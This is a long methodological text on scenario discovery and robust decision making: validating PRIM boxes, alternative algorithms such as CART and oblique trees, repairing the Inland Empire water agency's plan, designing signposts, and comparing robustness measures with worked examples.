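PRIM chooses each cut to raise density in one set of runs, so some limits may reflect chance patterns. Bryant and Lempert used two checks to find limits they could drop.

In the first, resampling, the analyst reruns PRIM on random parts of the data and counts how often it limits the same factors. Kwakkel's *Source code for emat.workbench.analysis.prim* shows that the workbench uses ten random halves. For each half, it finds the box whose coverage is closest to the original box's and records which factors that box limits, then does the same for density.

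For box 21, coverage and density gave identical counts. PRIM limited the supply of cheap biomass, the price of further biomass and the demand elasticity in all ten halves. It limited production cost in nine, biofuel yield and electricity production in two each, and the other three factors in none. So the choice of main factors does not depend on a few unusual runs. However, the test is lenient because the halves overlap, they all come from the same 882 runs, and a factor counts even if its limit excludes almost nothing.

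The second check gives each limit a quasi-p-value, which estimates how likely it is that the limit raised the box's density by chance. The analyst removes that limit, leaves the others in place, and measures how far density falls.

Removing the limit on production cost expands the box from 87 runs to 95 and adds one failure, for a total of 68. The failure rate in the larger box, q, is 68/95, or 0.716. If someone drew 87 runs at that rate, the chance of getting at least 67 failures would be:

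quasi-p-value = sum over k from 67 to 87 of C(87, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(87 − k) = 0.157

C(87, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 87. Each term is the probability of exactly k failures, and the sum covers every result at least as extreme as the observed one. The production cost limit's quasi-p-value of 0.16 is well above the usual cut-off of 0.05, while those for the other three limits are all below 0.00001. The workbench's developers therefore dropped the production cost limit and kept the rest.

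The result is called a quasi-p-value because it breaks an assumption of ordinary p-values, that the analyst chose the comparison before seeing the data. PRIM used the data to pick each limit from up to 18 candidates because it raised density, which makes every limit look more significant than it is.

The test has the opposite problem when a limit removes only a few runs. Of the eight runs excluded by the production cost limit, one is a failure (12.5 per cent), compared with 77 per cent of those inside box 21. Very cheap biofuel probably helps to keep costs down, which would explain why PRIM limited this factor in nine of the ten halves. But the test compares two boxes that share 87 runs. Even if all eight excluded runs had been successes, the quasi-p-value would have been about 0.11, so this limit could not have passed.

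A better reason to drop the limit is that the analyst loses little by doing so. Density falls from 0.770 to 0.716, coverage rises from 0.753 to 0.764, and people have three conditions to discuss instead of four. If a company seriously expected to make biofuel for less than $73 a unit, the analyst should look at those eight runs again.

The original study of the policy, which used a separate set of 2,582 futures, provides some support for the three remaining conditions. Lempert lists the same three factors among the causes of the highest costs, along with the cost of wind power, which affects the electricity market.

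### Stating the result

Decision makers need the finding in words:

*The 25 per cent requirement is likely to be very expensive if cheap biomass is limited to about 750 million tons, further biomass costs more than about $150 a ton, and motorists barely cut back when fuel prices rise.*

This makes economic sense. Fuel producers need a lot of biomass to supply a quarter of the country's motor fuel, and when the cheap supply runs out, they have to buy the expensive kind. If motorists also keep driving as much as before, total fuel use stays high, and so does the amount of biofuel producers must make. An analyst should be able to explain any box in this way. If nobody can, the box may reflect an error in the model or an accident of the sample.

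The limits are rounded here because their exact values depend on the sample of futures. PRIM places each limit between neighbouring runs, so the workbench reports the limit on cheap biomass as 755.799988 million tons, although nothing special happens at that figure.

Of all the runs, 95 (11 per cent) meet all three conditions, and these include 76 per cent of the failures. About 70 per cent of these runs fail, compared with fewer than 3 per cent of the rest. Like the water agency's 120 failures in 200 futures, these shares are not probabilities.

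Twenty-seven runs meet all three conditions and still succeed, because of other factors or because they lie near the edge of the box. Lempert also points out that the model covers only the year 2025 and leaves out the incentive that such a policy would give companies to develop better technology.

Another 21 failures lie outside the box. To look for a second box, the developers removed the first box's 95 runs and searched the remaining 787. The densest box PRIM found had a density of 0.354, below the required minimum of 0.8, so the program reported no second box. With only 21 failures left, a density of 0.354 must mean 17 failures in 48 runs. The tutorial calls the 0.354 coverage, but the source code applies the minimum to density.

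"No second box" may be too strong a conclusion. Those 48 runs contain 17 of the 21 remaining failures, and they fail 13 times as often as the 787 runs as a whole. The search also stopped there because one more cut would have made the box smaller than the minimum size. A density of 0.354 is too low for a confident warning, but an analyst could still tell the decision makers that most of the remaining failures occur in one small region.

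The tutorial also runs a classification tree (CART, an alternative to PRIM) on the full data, which locates some of the missed failures. Ten of the 21 are among 44 runs in which further biomass costs less than about $148 a ton, so they lie just outside the first box or well below it. In these runs demand is even less responsive, with an elasticity weaker than −0.32, and producers get less than 89 gallons of biofuel from each ton of biomass. The policy can therefore become very expensive even when biomass is fairly cheap. Demand seems to be the most important of the three conditions, since only one of the 528 runs (out of 882) with an elasticity stronger than −0.44 failed.

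## Checking a discovered scenario and choosing another algorithm

A box limits each factor separately, and failures don't always fit that shape. In ten of the failures that the renewable-energy box missed, for instance, very unresponsive demand seems to have offset cheaper biomass, and a box can't represent that kind of trade-off. Researchers have proposed other algorithms to address this problem and several others, but their results are often harder to interpret.

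### Slanted and curved failure regions

Suppose a water company has 130 million litres a day to spare. Its plan fails if extra demand and lost supply together exceed that amount. The company tests five levels of each.

| Supply lost | Demand +10 | Demand +30 | Demand +50 | Demand +70 | Demand +90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | works | works | fails | fails | fails |
| 70 | works | works | works | fails | fails |
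| 50 | works | works | works | works | fails |
| 30 | works | works | works | works | works |
| 10 | works | works | works | works | works |

Six of the 25 runs fail, and a diagonal line separates them from the successes. A box with both factors at 70 or more contains four runs, all failures, so its density is 1 but its coverage is only 0.67. Lowering both limits to 50 raises coverage to 1 but adds three successes, which cuts density to 0.67. Planners who saw only the smaller box might think they were safe as long as demand rose by no more than 50, but a rise of 50 leads to failure if supply also falls by 90.

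The three successes in the larger box all lie in its mildest corner. Analysts can look for this pattern by plotting the runs against each pair of factors that the box limits. If they see that failure depends on the sum of two factors, they can treat that sum as a new factor and run PRIM again. In this example, PRIM then gives a single readable limit, "demand plus loss above 130", with perfect coverage and density.

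When nobody knows which factors combine, an algorithm can look for the combinations. Dalal, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Improving scenario discovery using orthogonal rotations*, proposed rotating the axes before running PRIM. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the directions in which the failures are most spread out. PRIM then draws an ordinary box along those directions, so the box is tilted relative to the original factors.

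Ter Horst (2025), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, a master's thesis, tried this on an artificial failure region shaped like a tilted rectangle. Rotation raised coverage from 79 to 87 per cent and density from 80 to 88 per cent. But PRIM's own box had simple limits, 0.17 to 0.77 on one factor and 0.20 to 0.80 on the other. One of the two conditions for the rotated box was:

1.39 ≤ 2.11 × first factor + 2.75 × second factor ≤ 3.48

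With nine factors, a single condition could involve all nine. A more restricted version rotates the axes only within groups of related factors, so that each combination has some meaning. However, ter Horst found only one published use of it.

Rotation also turns the whole data set by the same angle, so it can't follow an edge that changes direction. If the failures fill a circle, the smallest square around them has a density of 0.79 and the largest square inside them has a coverage of 0.64, whatever the angle of the squares.

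### Several separate regions

A reservoir plan might fail in very wet futures because of floods and in very dry ones because of shortages. A single box containing both kinds of failure would also include the moderate futures in between, where the plan works.

Analysts using EMA Workbench can follow a procedure from Guivarch and colleagues that relabels the first box's runs as successes before the next search instead of removing them. A second box that overlaps the first then loses density, which steers PRIM toward other regions.

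Classification and regression trees (CART) divide up all the runs in one procedure. The algorithm finds the factor and threshold that best separate failures from successes, splits the runs there, and repeats the search within each part. It usually scores a split by Gini impurity, which for a group with a share p of failures is:

impurity = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

A group of only failures or only successes scores 0, and an even mixture scores 0.5. The water company's 25 runs score 0.365 before any split. Splitting them at a lost supply between 50 and 70 gives one group of ten runs with five failures (0.5) and another of fifteen runs with one failure (0.124). The average score, weighted by the number of runs, is 0.275. No other split scores lower, although splitting demand at the same point scores the same. CART then keeps splitting each part until it is pure enough or too small, and each final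 part is a box.

CART handles separate regions well but tends to break up single ones. In the water example, it needs three boxes arranged like steps along the diagonal to isolate the six failures, and the analyst has to recognise that the boxes describe one problem. Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) write in *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* that CART often beats PRIM on coverage and density but frequently needs too many regions to be useful for policy. The splits can also be unstable, according to the CEVE 421/521 university lecture *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery*. A slightly different sample may change the first split, and every later split depends on it. CART can still provide a second check with little effort, as it did for the renewable-energy data.

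### Blurred boundaries

In many models, successes and failures are mixed together near the boundary between them. Ter Horst and colleagues give three reasons: some models include random events, some respond to their inputs in very non-linear ways, and some have tipping points where a tiny change in an input has a large effect.

When a scenario's edges are blurred, an algorithm that keeps splitting until each part contains only one class of case will fit random variation in the sample. In ter Horst's tests, a tree with slanted splits used 16 regions to describe a rectangle with sharp edges and 49 to describe the same rectangle with blurred ones. Setting a minimum size for each region prevents much of this overfitting but slightly lowers density.

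Logistic regression avoids the sharp edge by fitting an equation that gives each future a probability of failure. The analyst can then report that failure becomes steadily more common as rainfall increases. These probabilities describe the sampled runs and are not forecasts. In its basic form, the method assumes a straight boundary, and its result is an equation or a shaded map, which is harder to remember than two or three limits. Ter Horst and colleagues consider its advantages over PRIM unclear so far.

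### Changing how PRIM searches

The correction described earlier for categorical factors divides the gain in density by the number of runs removed. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen also examined a rule that takes account of how many runs remain:

score = (share of failures after − share before) × runs left ÷ runs removed

In the earlier flood example, this rule gives a score of 0.05 for removing every run with working pumps and 0.25 for removing the two driest runs. The thin slice therefore scores five times as high, compared with about three times under the simpler correction. Both rules still produce an ordinary box, so the result is just as easy to read. According to ter Horst and colleagues, a changed scoring rule is the only modification of PRIM that analysts have adopted widely, and they adopted it because it became the default in the most popular software.

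Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen also adapted PRIM to data with more than two outcomes, such as cheap, expensive and ruinous, by using Gini impurity to score cuts. Analysts usually run PRIM once for each outcome, which can produce overlapping boxes, so that a future in the overlap belongs to two scenarios. This matters little to someone repairing a plan, but it confuses people who want a distinct story for each scenario.

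Another criticism of PRIM is that each cut considers only density, so the analyst has to weigh coverage and the number of limits afterwards. Kwakkel (2019), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, searched for boxes that did well on all three. These boxes were slightly better than PRIM's on every measure, but the two methods found essentially the same regions. Each box is as easy to read as one of PRIM's, though the analyst has more trade-offs to choose from. The main advantage of Kwakkel's method is that analysts can add other aims to the search, such as stability.

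### Few failures and many irrelevant factors

Arzamasov and Böhm built a small example to show what happens when failures are scarce. It has five factors, but only two affect failure. A future fails when the first of these is above 0.6 and the second is above 0.8, both on scales from 0 to 1. About 8 per cent of futures fail. A sample of 100 runs contained nine real failures, plus one success that they had mislabelled as a failure to imitate noise.

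PRIM restricted factors that had no effect. Nine failures can't fill the range of an irrelevant factor, so they left gaps near the ends, and trimming those gaps removed only successes. The minimum box size of 20 runs was also a problem, because a box with nine real failures had to include at least 11 other runs.

One response is to run PRIM many times, each time with a random selection of factors, and combine the resulting boxes. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, found that this version was less prone to overfitting (describing accidents of the sample) and performed better on new data. Arzamasov and Böhm found less benefit in a version that keeps only the boxes that no other box beats on both coverage and density. Over 33 test problems with 400 runs each, the average density of the purest box was 81 per cent, the same as for ordinary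 PRIM. Each remaining box is easy to read, but an analyst who gets several with different factors has to explain why one of them is the scenario.

Arzamasov and Böhm's own method, later named REDS, fits a fast statistical model first:

1. Run the simulation a few hundred times.
2. Train a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict failure from the factors.
3. Generate 100,000 new futures and let the forest label them.
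4. Run PRIM on the new futures.

With 400 simulation runs, density rose from 81 per cent to 91–93 per cent, depending on whether the forest supplied yes-or-no labels or probabilities. Ordinary PRIM needed 1,600 runs to reach 91 per cent, so the method saved about three quarters of the runs. In the 19 problems that had irrelevant factors, ordinary PRIM mistakenly limited an average of 2.8 of them, compared with 0.1 when the forest supplied yes-or-no labels.

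The final box is as easy to read, and often easier because it has fewer limits. But it describes the forest's predictions, and people can't inspect a forest as they can a short list of conditions, so an analyst should run the real simulation on new futures inside and outside the box before reporting it. The forest also can't learn about a kind of failure that was absent from the original runs.

Another way to save runs is to choose them as the search proceeds. Torres Lahoz and colleagues describe a procedure that finds a box, adds a run inside it or on its border, and then searches again. This sharpens the limits without changing the form of the result, but an analyst who samples only around the first box may never find a second. They also cite a rule of thumb for the initial sample:

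sampling density = (number of runs)^(1 ÷ number of factors)

The result should be at least 1.5 to 3. It is 2.1 for the renewable-energy data, which have 882 runs and nine factors. It is only 1.2 for a model with 46 factors and 10,000 runs, which would need more than 100 million runs to reach 1.5. The rule is crude because it counts irrelevant factors too, but it shows why removing those factors helps so much.

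### The 2026 benchmark

Most comparisons of these algorithms used a few test cases, often designed with one method in mind. Ter Horst and colleagues built a common set of eight artificial failure regions whose true shapes are known. Five have two factors: a rectangle, a barbell (two circles joined by a bar), a segment of a ring, a sine wave and a star. The other three have three factors: a barbell, a ring segment and a saddle. All are hard to fit with axis-aligned boxes because their edges are slanted, curved or both.

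The researchers can make each problem harder by blurring the edge of the shape. They relabel some points outside it as failures, with a probability that falls exponentially with distance. They can also add random factors that have no effect, up to a total of 30.

They used the benchmark to test oblique decision trees, which work like CART but can split on a weighted sum of factors. In principle, four such splits could outline a tilted rectangle exactly. Ter Horst had compared six of these trees on the artificial shapes and then tested the best two with up to 30 factors. HHCART(D)'s accuracy stayed steady as irrelevant factors were added, while the other tree became much less accurate, so they compared HHCART(D) with PRIM and CART.

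That final comparison covered only the rectangle and the two-factor barbell, with 10,000 points and moderately blurred edges, so it doesn't show how PRIM compares with the oblique tree in 30 dimensions.

| Shape | Algorithm | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
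| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D), four levels of splits | 1 | 88% | 79% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D), six levels of splits | 3 | 83% | 83% |

Ter Horst and colleagues conclude, on grounds of readability, that the oblique tree did not outperform PRIM. On coverage and density alone, this is debatable. The tree scored slightly higher on both for the rectangle, and for the barbell its harmonic mean of the two was 0.83, against 0.79 for PRIM. But even the tree's single-region description of the barbell needed four inequalities, each involving a weighted sum of both factors, and the three-region version needed seven. PRIM described the barbell with two boxes, one around each circle. The number of regions and inequalities is only a proxy for readability, which Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) studied with human users in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective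 decision support*.

The tree missed the rectangle's simple outline because it tests few directions at each split, only six when there are two factors and two outcomes. It also picks the best immediate split without accounting for how later splits will fit together. A different oblique tree might do better, so the result is stronger evidence against this algorithm than against slanted splits in general.

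A larger test in ter Horst's thesis gave a similar result. It used 10,000 runs of a European energy model with 46 factors. The cases of interest were successes, in which renewables supplied more than 40 per cent of energy by 2050. One PRIM box that limited two factors had 62 per cent coverage and 64 per cent density. The oblique tree needed eight regions and five factors to match those figures. Its splits were barely slanted, with nearly all the weight on one factor, so readers would have had to work through long equations that were almost the same as simple limits. Rotating the axes gave the same result as ordinary PRIM.

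PRIM is therefore a sensible default, with CART as a check for separate regions and a fast statistical model when runs are expensive.

### A checklist for someone else's scenario

1. Base rate of failure: find out what share of all the runs failed. PRIM's purest two-factor box for the European energy model has a density of 72 per cent, the same as the final box for the American renewable-energy policy. But the base rates were 46 and 10 per cent, so the American conditions made the outcome seven times as common and the European ones only about one and a half times.

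2. Coverage: ask what happens outside the box. Fewer than 3 per cent of the American runs outside the box failed, while about a third of the European runs outside the box still had the outcome of interest.

3. Density: ask where the successes inside the box lie, since a cluster in one corner suggests a slanted edge. Density should also hold up on new runs that the algorithm did not use.

4. Number of limits: with more than three, ask how much coverage and density would change without each one. The guide OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis* also advises checking that boxes make physical sense.

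5. Stability under resampling: the same factors should appear when the analyst repeats the search on other samples, with similar limits. Arzamasov and Böhm measure this by dividing the volume that two boxes share by the total volume they cover. PRIM averaged only 0.43 in their tests with 400 runs, so exact limits from a small sample deserve little trust.

6. Sensitivity to the failure threshold: ask for the results with a slightly stricter and a slightly looser definition of failure. If the water company had 110 million litres to spare instead of 130, failures would rise from six to ten, and the coverage of the smaller box would fall from 0.67 to 0.40. The same two factors would still matter, so the company would only need to move the limits.

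## Turning failure conditions into a better plan

Planners with a well-tested failure scenario know the conditions under which their plan is likely to fail. They still have to decide whether those conditions are likely enough to be worth preparing for and, if so, how to change the plan.

### How likely the scenario has to be

Analysts can help with the first decision by drawing a trade-off plot. The horizontal axis is the probability of the failure scenario, p, and the vertical axis is expected cost or some other measure of performance. Analysts average each strategy's cost over the runs inside the scenario's box, do the same for the runs outside it, and combine the two averages:

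expected cost = p × average cost inside + (1 − p) × average cost outside

Each strategy gives a straight line. Suppose a safer plan costs more than the existing one if the scenario doesn't happen and less if it does. The lines then cross at:

crossing probability = extra cost outside ÷ (extra cost outside + saving inside)

Here is an example with invented numbers, in millions of dollars.

| Probability of the scenario | Existing plan | Safer plan |
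|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 120 | 130 |
| 0.2 | 140 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 170 |
| 1 | 300 | 220 |

The safer plan costs 20 more outside the scenario and saves 80 inside it, so the crossing probability is 20 ÷ (20 + 80), or 20 per cent. Two people who put the scenario's probability at 30 and 70 per cent should both switch to the safer plan, so they don't need to agree on the probability. Plotting expected regret instead of cost gives the same crossing, because regret subtracts the best available cost in each future, and that amount is the same for both plans.

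Using a trade-off plot requires less agreement than using a forecast. In a study for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, the Californian water wholesaler described earlier, a probability-weighted analysis gave the existing plan only a 7 per cent chance of a shortage if the region met its recycling and groundwater goals. *Embracing Uncertainty* (Raucher and Raucher, 2015), a collection of case studies from water utilities, reports that the managers didn't believe the probabilities and rejected the method. With a trade-off plot, they would only have had to judge whether the scenario was more or less likely than the crossing probability.

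The plot still depends on unstated probabilities, because a simple average treats every run inside the box as equally likely. If the worst futures in the box should get less weight, the averages inside might fall to 260 and 210, and the crossing would move from 0.2 to 0.29. Analysts should therefore try several weightings and report the range of crossings.

With two failure scenarios, the plot becomes a map with the probability of one scenario on each axis, like the chart from the carbon tax study. *Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert, 2017) includes such a map for the Colorado River. Current management is best in one region of the map, while much more drastic policies may be needed in another.

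### Options for the Inland Empire

The Inland Empire study is a good example of repair because the analysts compared several ways to fix the same plan. Lempert notes in slides on the project that the agency served 800,000 people and might add 300,000 by 2025. The agency got 56 per cent of its water from groundwater, 32 per cent from imports and only 1 per cent from recycling.

RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) reports that projections from 21 climate models suggested winter precipitation by 2030 could be anywhere from 10 per cent higher to 20 per cent lower. The existing plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter, so the RAND team concentrated on 200 futures in which precipitation fell. The plan's 120 failures therefore all occurred in dry futures.

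For each future, the model added up the present-value costs of supplying water and of shortages until 2040. It priced shortages at about 2.5 times the current cost of imported water. A run failed if the total exceeded $3.75 billion. In one failed run, supply cost $3.4 billion and shortages another $1.9 billion. Failure was likely when the three conditions described earlier (less rain, scarcer imports and less seepage into the groundwater basin) occurred together.

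Planners can respond to such conditions with shaping and hedging actions. The agency couldn't shape the rainfall, but it could help refill the basin by capturing storm water and adding more recycled water. To hedge against losing imports, it could, for example, use water more efficiently, recycle more of it sooner, or expand a programme that stored water for dry years.

A hedge has to address the condition that makes the plan fail. Stored water helps in a temporary drought, but RAND found that the storage programme did not help when precipitation declined permanently, which was one of the three failure conditions.

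### Writing an adaptive strategy as a rule

An adaptive strategy postpones some actions until a signpost shows that they are needed. To test one, analysts have to turn it into a rule that a model can follow without human judgement. The Inland Empire rule worked roughly like this:

1. Carry out the 2005 plan, plus any extra actions chosen for the present.
2. Every five years, calculate the average surplus of available supply over demand.
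3. If the average is below a set threshold, use water more efficiently and capture more storm water.
4. Otherwise, change nothing until the next check.

The surplus is the signpost, and the measures in step 3 are the contingent actions, which the agency never has to pay for in a mild future.

The team compared nine plans: the existing one, four that added actions immediately and then never changed, and four that followed the rule. Lempert and Groves (2010), in *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change*, report that the rule alone eliminated 72 per cent of the high-cost outcomes. MEDIATION's *Robust Decision Making*, a policy brief on climate adaptation, adds that each adaptive plan failed less often than its fixed counterpart.

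Adaptivity does not seem to have been the key to the repair. In RAND's ranking, a fixed plan that improved efficiency immediately failed less often than three of the four adaptive plans. The adaptive plans relied partly on the same measure but started it later. The plan that failed least often was also fixed, and took all the measures at once.

Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it saves something, and here it seems to have saved little money. The agency expected local water to become cheaper than imports, so acting sooner reduced its costs as well as its risks. If an early-action plan is cheaper both inside and outside the failure scenario, the lines on the trade-off plot never cross, and the choice doesn't depend on how likely the scenario is. The model left out the remaining reasons to wait. RAND suggested that early action might take too much staff time and political capital.

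### Testing the repaired plan

Next, analysts run the repaired plan through the same futures, label the failures again and search for a new box. Using the same futures lets them compare the two plans case by case. If failures fall from 120 to 30, the repair may have fixed 90 and caused none, or it may have fixed 100 and caused 10 new ones. In the second case, the repair would have created a new vulnerability.

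Analysts should also test the repaired plan on futures that they did not use when designing the repair, and usually on more of them, because thirty failures give PRIM little data. At a failure rate of 15 per cent, producing 120 failures again would take 800 runs. If the search finds a new scenario, analysts can draw another trade-off plot to see whether a further repair is worth its cost.

A wider test can also fail to produce a clear scenario. The Inland Empire team eventually examined more than 2,000 combinations of supply, demand, climate and management actions but, according to Raucher and Raucher, could not find a small set of threats. They also say that the three original conditions came from nine scenarios in the agency's plan, whereas RAND traces them to the 200 dry futures. Either way, the agency had hoped for a few conditions to monitor and found a long list of threats much less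 useful.

When a plan can fail in many ways, planners can monitor a result, such as the water surplus, which shrinks whatever the cause of the failure. But they learn about the problem later than if they had monitored its causes.

The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, a much larger wholesaler, had more success with specific signposts. In *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning*, Groves, Bloom and colleagues (2015) chose early warning indicators based on the scenarios in which the district's 2010 plan failed. One such scenario, described by Raucher and Raucher, combined unusually fast growth in demand in hot, dry areas with certain changes in temperature and precipitation. Planners can track where demand is growing long before that growth causes a shortage.

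### Signposts that come too late

A condition that defines a failure scenario may be a poor signpost if it takes too long to detect. Suppose a region's annual rainfall typically differs from its long-run average by 35 per cent. An average over n years will then typically be off by 35 ÷ √n per cent. To detect a 10 per cent decline with reasonable confidence, planners might want an error of at most 5 per cent. That would take 49 years of data, nearly twice the 25-year horizon of the Inland Empire agency's 2005 plan.

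A signpost based on the surplus can be late too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a city's surplus shrinks by 3 units a year, and that the city checks its five-year average every five years. New waterworks take four years to build. A threshold of 10 may sound cautious, but the average of a steadily falling surplus is two years out of date. By the time it is below 10, the actual surplus is below 4, and the city will be short of water before the works open. To be safe, it needs:

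threshold = yearly decline × (years to build + delay from averaging + longest wait for a check)

This gives 3 × (4 + 2 + 5), or 33 units. Checking every year would reduce it to 21.

A high threshold also has a drawback, because an ordinary dry spell can then trigger construction that the city doesn't need. Analysts can test different thresholds the same way they test different plans. The model must also apply the rule using only the information planners would have at the time, with its delays and measurement errors. Otherwise the adaptive plan will look better than it is. Even then, analysts are assuming that someone will act when the surplus falls below the threshold, and a real board may prefer to wait for another year of data.

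### Repairs that move the failure to another goal

A repair can also help with one goal but make another harder to meet. If a city recycles its wastewater, for example, that water may no longer flow into a river. Suppose the existing plan exceeds its cost limit in 120 of 200 futures and leaves the river too low in 10, while a repaired plan exceeds the limit in 30 and leaves the river too low in 75. Judged by cost alone, the repair removes three quarters of the failures, but the repaired plan could still miss at least one goal in as many as 105 futures if no future has both failures.

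To catch this, analysts need to score each goal separately before and after the repair, and run scenario discovery on any goal that gets worse. They can't do this for a goal left out of the framing step. The Inland Empire analysis combined supply and shortage costs into one total, which made the plans easy to compare but could not show whether a plan exhausted the agency's staff.

### Searching for strategies by optimisation

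People usually propose the strategies in an RDM study, and they can think of only a limited number. The Inland Empire agency had five possible enhancements. If it could carry out each one now, later or never, there would be 243 combinations, and trying ten thresholds for the later actions would give up to 2,430. Testing them all in 200 futures would take nearly half a million runs.

Many-objective RDM uses an optimisation algorithm to search for candidate strategies. Kasprzyk and colleagues published an early study of this kind in 2013. The algorithm is usually evolutionary, like the genetic algorithm in the carbon tax study, but it scores strategies on several goals at once. It keeps those that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other candidate does better on one goal without doing worse on another. It would drop a plan that costs 130 and causes 10 days of shortage if another costs 120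 and causes 5. It would keep a plan that costs 100 and causes 20 days, because that plan is the cheapest. Analysts then test the remaining strategies over many futures and look for vulnerabilities as usual.

If the algorithm scores strategies in only one expected future, it may discard a plan that is slightly worse in that future but much better in others. Shavazipour and Stewart (2023), in *A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework*, instead treat each goal in each scenario as a separate objective. Their method looks for one initial decision shared by all scenarios and a later decision for each scenario.

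The number of objectives grows quickly. With four possible scenarios at each of three stages, there are 64 possible sequences, and three goals make 192 objectives. Few strategies are worse than another on all 192, so the algorithm can rule out very few. Shavazipour and Stewart also propose a simpler version that plans one step ahead, waits to see what happens, and then plans again. This takes less computing but may miss the long-term effects of the first decision.

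### What the agency did

By 2008, according to RAND, the Inland Empire agency was using the results to explain to partner agencies the benefits of its existing plan and to argue for more aggressive action. Raucher and Raucher, who interviewed the agency's former general manager, Richard Atwater, write that the agency used the RDM results to expand and speed up its investment in recycled water and groundwater desalination.

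However, they write that the additional analysis did not affect the agency's final decision. Perhaps the study mainly helped managers defend investments they already favoured. Atwater was unsure whether support for the plan had grown because of the results or because a respected organisation had led the discussions.

In a survey at the end of the study, decision makers rated RDM slightly more useful than the other methods, although they needed a consultant to explain its charts. The agency chose ordinary scenario planning for its later plans, mainly because RDM was harder and more expensive to use.

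## Choosing a measure of robustness

RAND ranked the Inland Empire agency's nine plans by counting how many of the 200 futures each plan failed in. Other measures also reduce a plan's results to a single number, and they can put a different plan first. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) breaks every such measure down into three choices: what to record for each future (the score, the regret, or whether the plan met a target), which futures to use, and how to combine the results.

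### The rules and their formulas

In these formulas, v(s, f) is the score of strategy s in future f, where higher is better, and n is the number of futures.

The statistician Abraham Wald's rule, also called maximin, judges a strategy by its worst result. The planner chooses the strategy with the highest value of:

worst score = lowest v(s, f) over all futures

Leonard Savage, another statistician, used regret instead of the score. Under his rule, minimax regret, the planner chooses the strategy with the lowest value of:

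largest regret = highest r(s, f) over all futures

Here r(s, f) is the regret of strategy s in future f.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz combined the best and worst results, using a weight a between 0 (complete pessimism) and 1 (complete optimism):

Hurwicz score = a × highest v(s, f) + (1 − a) × lowest v(s, f)

The principle of insufficient reason, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats all futures as equally likely when there is no reason to think otherwise. The planner then compares averages:

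average score = sum of v(s, f) over all futures ÷ n

Starr's domain criterion measures how much of the space of possible futures a strategy can handle, meaning that its score is at least some threshold T. Analysts usually estimate this from the futures they have sampled:

share with acceptable performance = number of futures with v(s, f) ≥ T ÷ n

RDM analysts favour this count and a similar one that uses a limit R on regret:

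share with acceptable regret = number of futures with r(s, f) ≤ R ÷ n

Both counts are forms of satisficing, which philosophers both defend and criticise as a way to decide.

### Five futures and three strategies

Suppose a planner has three strategies and five futures.

| Strategy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Future 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
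| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 30 |

The best available score is 100 in each of the first four futures and 50 in the fifth. A's regret is therefore 0 in each of the first four futures and 50 in the fifth. B's is 50 in each of the first four and 0 in the fifth, and C's is 30 in each of the first four and 20 in the fifth.

| Measure | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
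| Worst score (Wald) | 0 | 50 | 30 | B |
| Largest regret (Savage) | 50 | 50 | 30 | C |
| Hurwicz score, a = 0.3 | 30 | 50 | 42 | B |
| Hurwicz score, a = 0.7 | 70 | 50 | 58 | A |
| Average score (Laplace) | 80 | 50 | 62 | A |
| Share of futures scoring at least 50 | 4/5 | 5/5 | 4/5 | B |
| Share with regret of at most 10 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 | A |
| Share with regret of at most 30 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 5/5 | C |

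Each strategy ranks first on at least two of the measures. Raising the regret limit from 10 to 30 moves C from last place to first, because its regret in the first four futures is exactly 30. All three strategies score 50 with a Hurwicz weight of 0.5, the default in rapid.robustness, a software package for calculating these measures.

The averages and the counts also depend on how many futures of each kind the analysts sampled. If they had included five futures like the fifth instead of one, B would have the highest average (50, against 48 for C and 44 for A) and the most futures with regret of at most 10. The worst scores and largest regrets would not change, because repeating a future adds no new scores or regrets.

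Minimax regret instead depends on which strategies are compared. If the planner removes B, A's largest regret falls from 50 to 30, the same as C's.

A has the highest expected score if the probability of the fifth future is below 50 per cent, and B does if it is above. At exactly 50 per cent all three tie, so C never has the highest expected score on its own. C suits a planner who can't settle on a probability and wants to avoid a large mistake in either direction.

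### A future in which every strategy fails

If we add a sixth future in which all three strategies score 0, Wald's rule can no longer separate them, because each has a worst score of 0. Minimax regret still picks C. All three strategies score the same in the new future, so each strategy's regret there is 0 and the largest regrets are still 50, 50 and 30.

The strategies also differ in the share of futures with regret of at most 10, which is now 5/6 for A, 2/6 for B and 1/6 for C. With a limit of 30, the shares are 5/6, 2/6 and 6/6. B still has the most futures with a score of at least 50.

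Adding the sixth future changes which strategy the Hurwicz rule selects. A cautious planner who puts a weight of 0.1 on the best result would have chosen B from the original five futures, where B scores 50, C scores 34 and A scores 10. With the sixth future added, A scores 10, C scores 7 and B scores 5, so the planner switches from the safest strategy to the riskiest because of a future in which the choice makes no difference.

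This can easily happen in practice, because analysts deliberately test wide ranges, and a wide enough range will probably include a future in which every plan fails. One remedy for Wald's rule is to compare the second-worst scores whenever the worst ones tie, which selects B again. If every plan fails in many futures, the planner has to keep comparing the next-worst scores until they differ.

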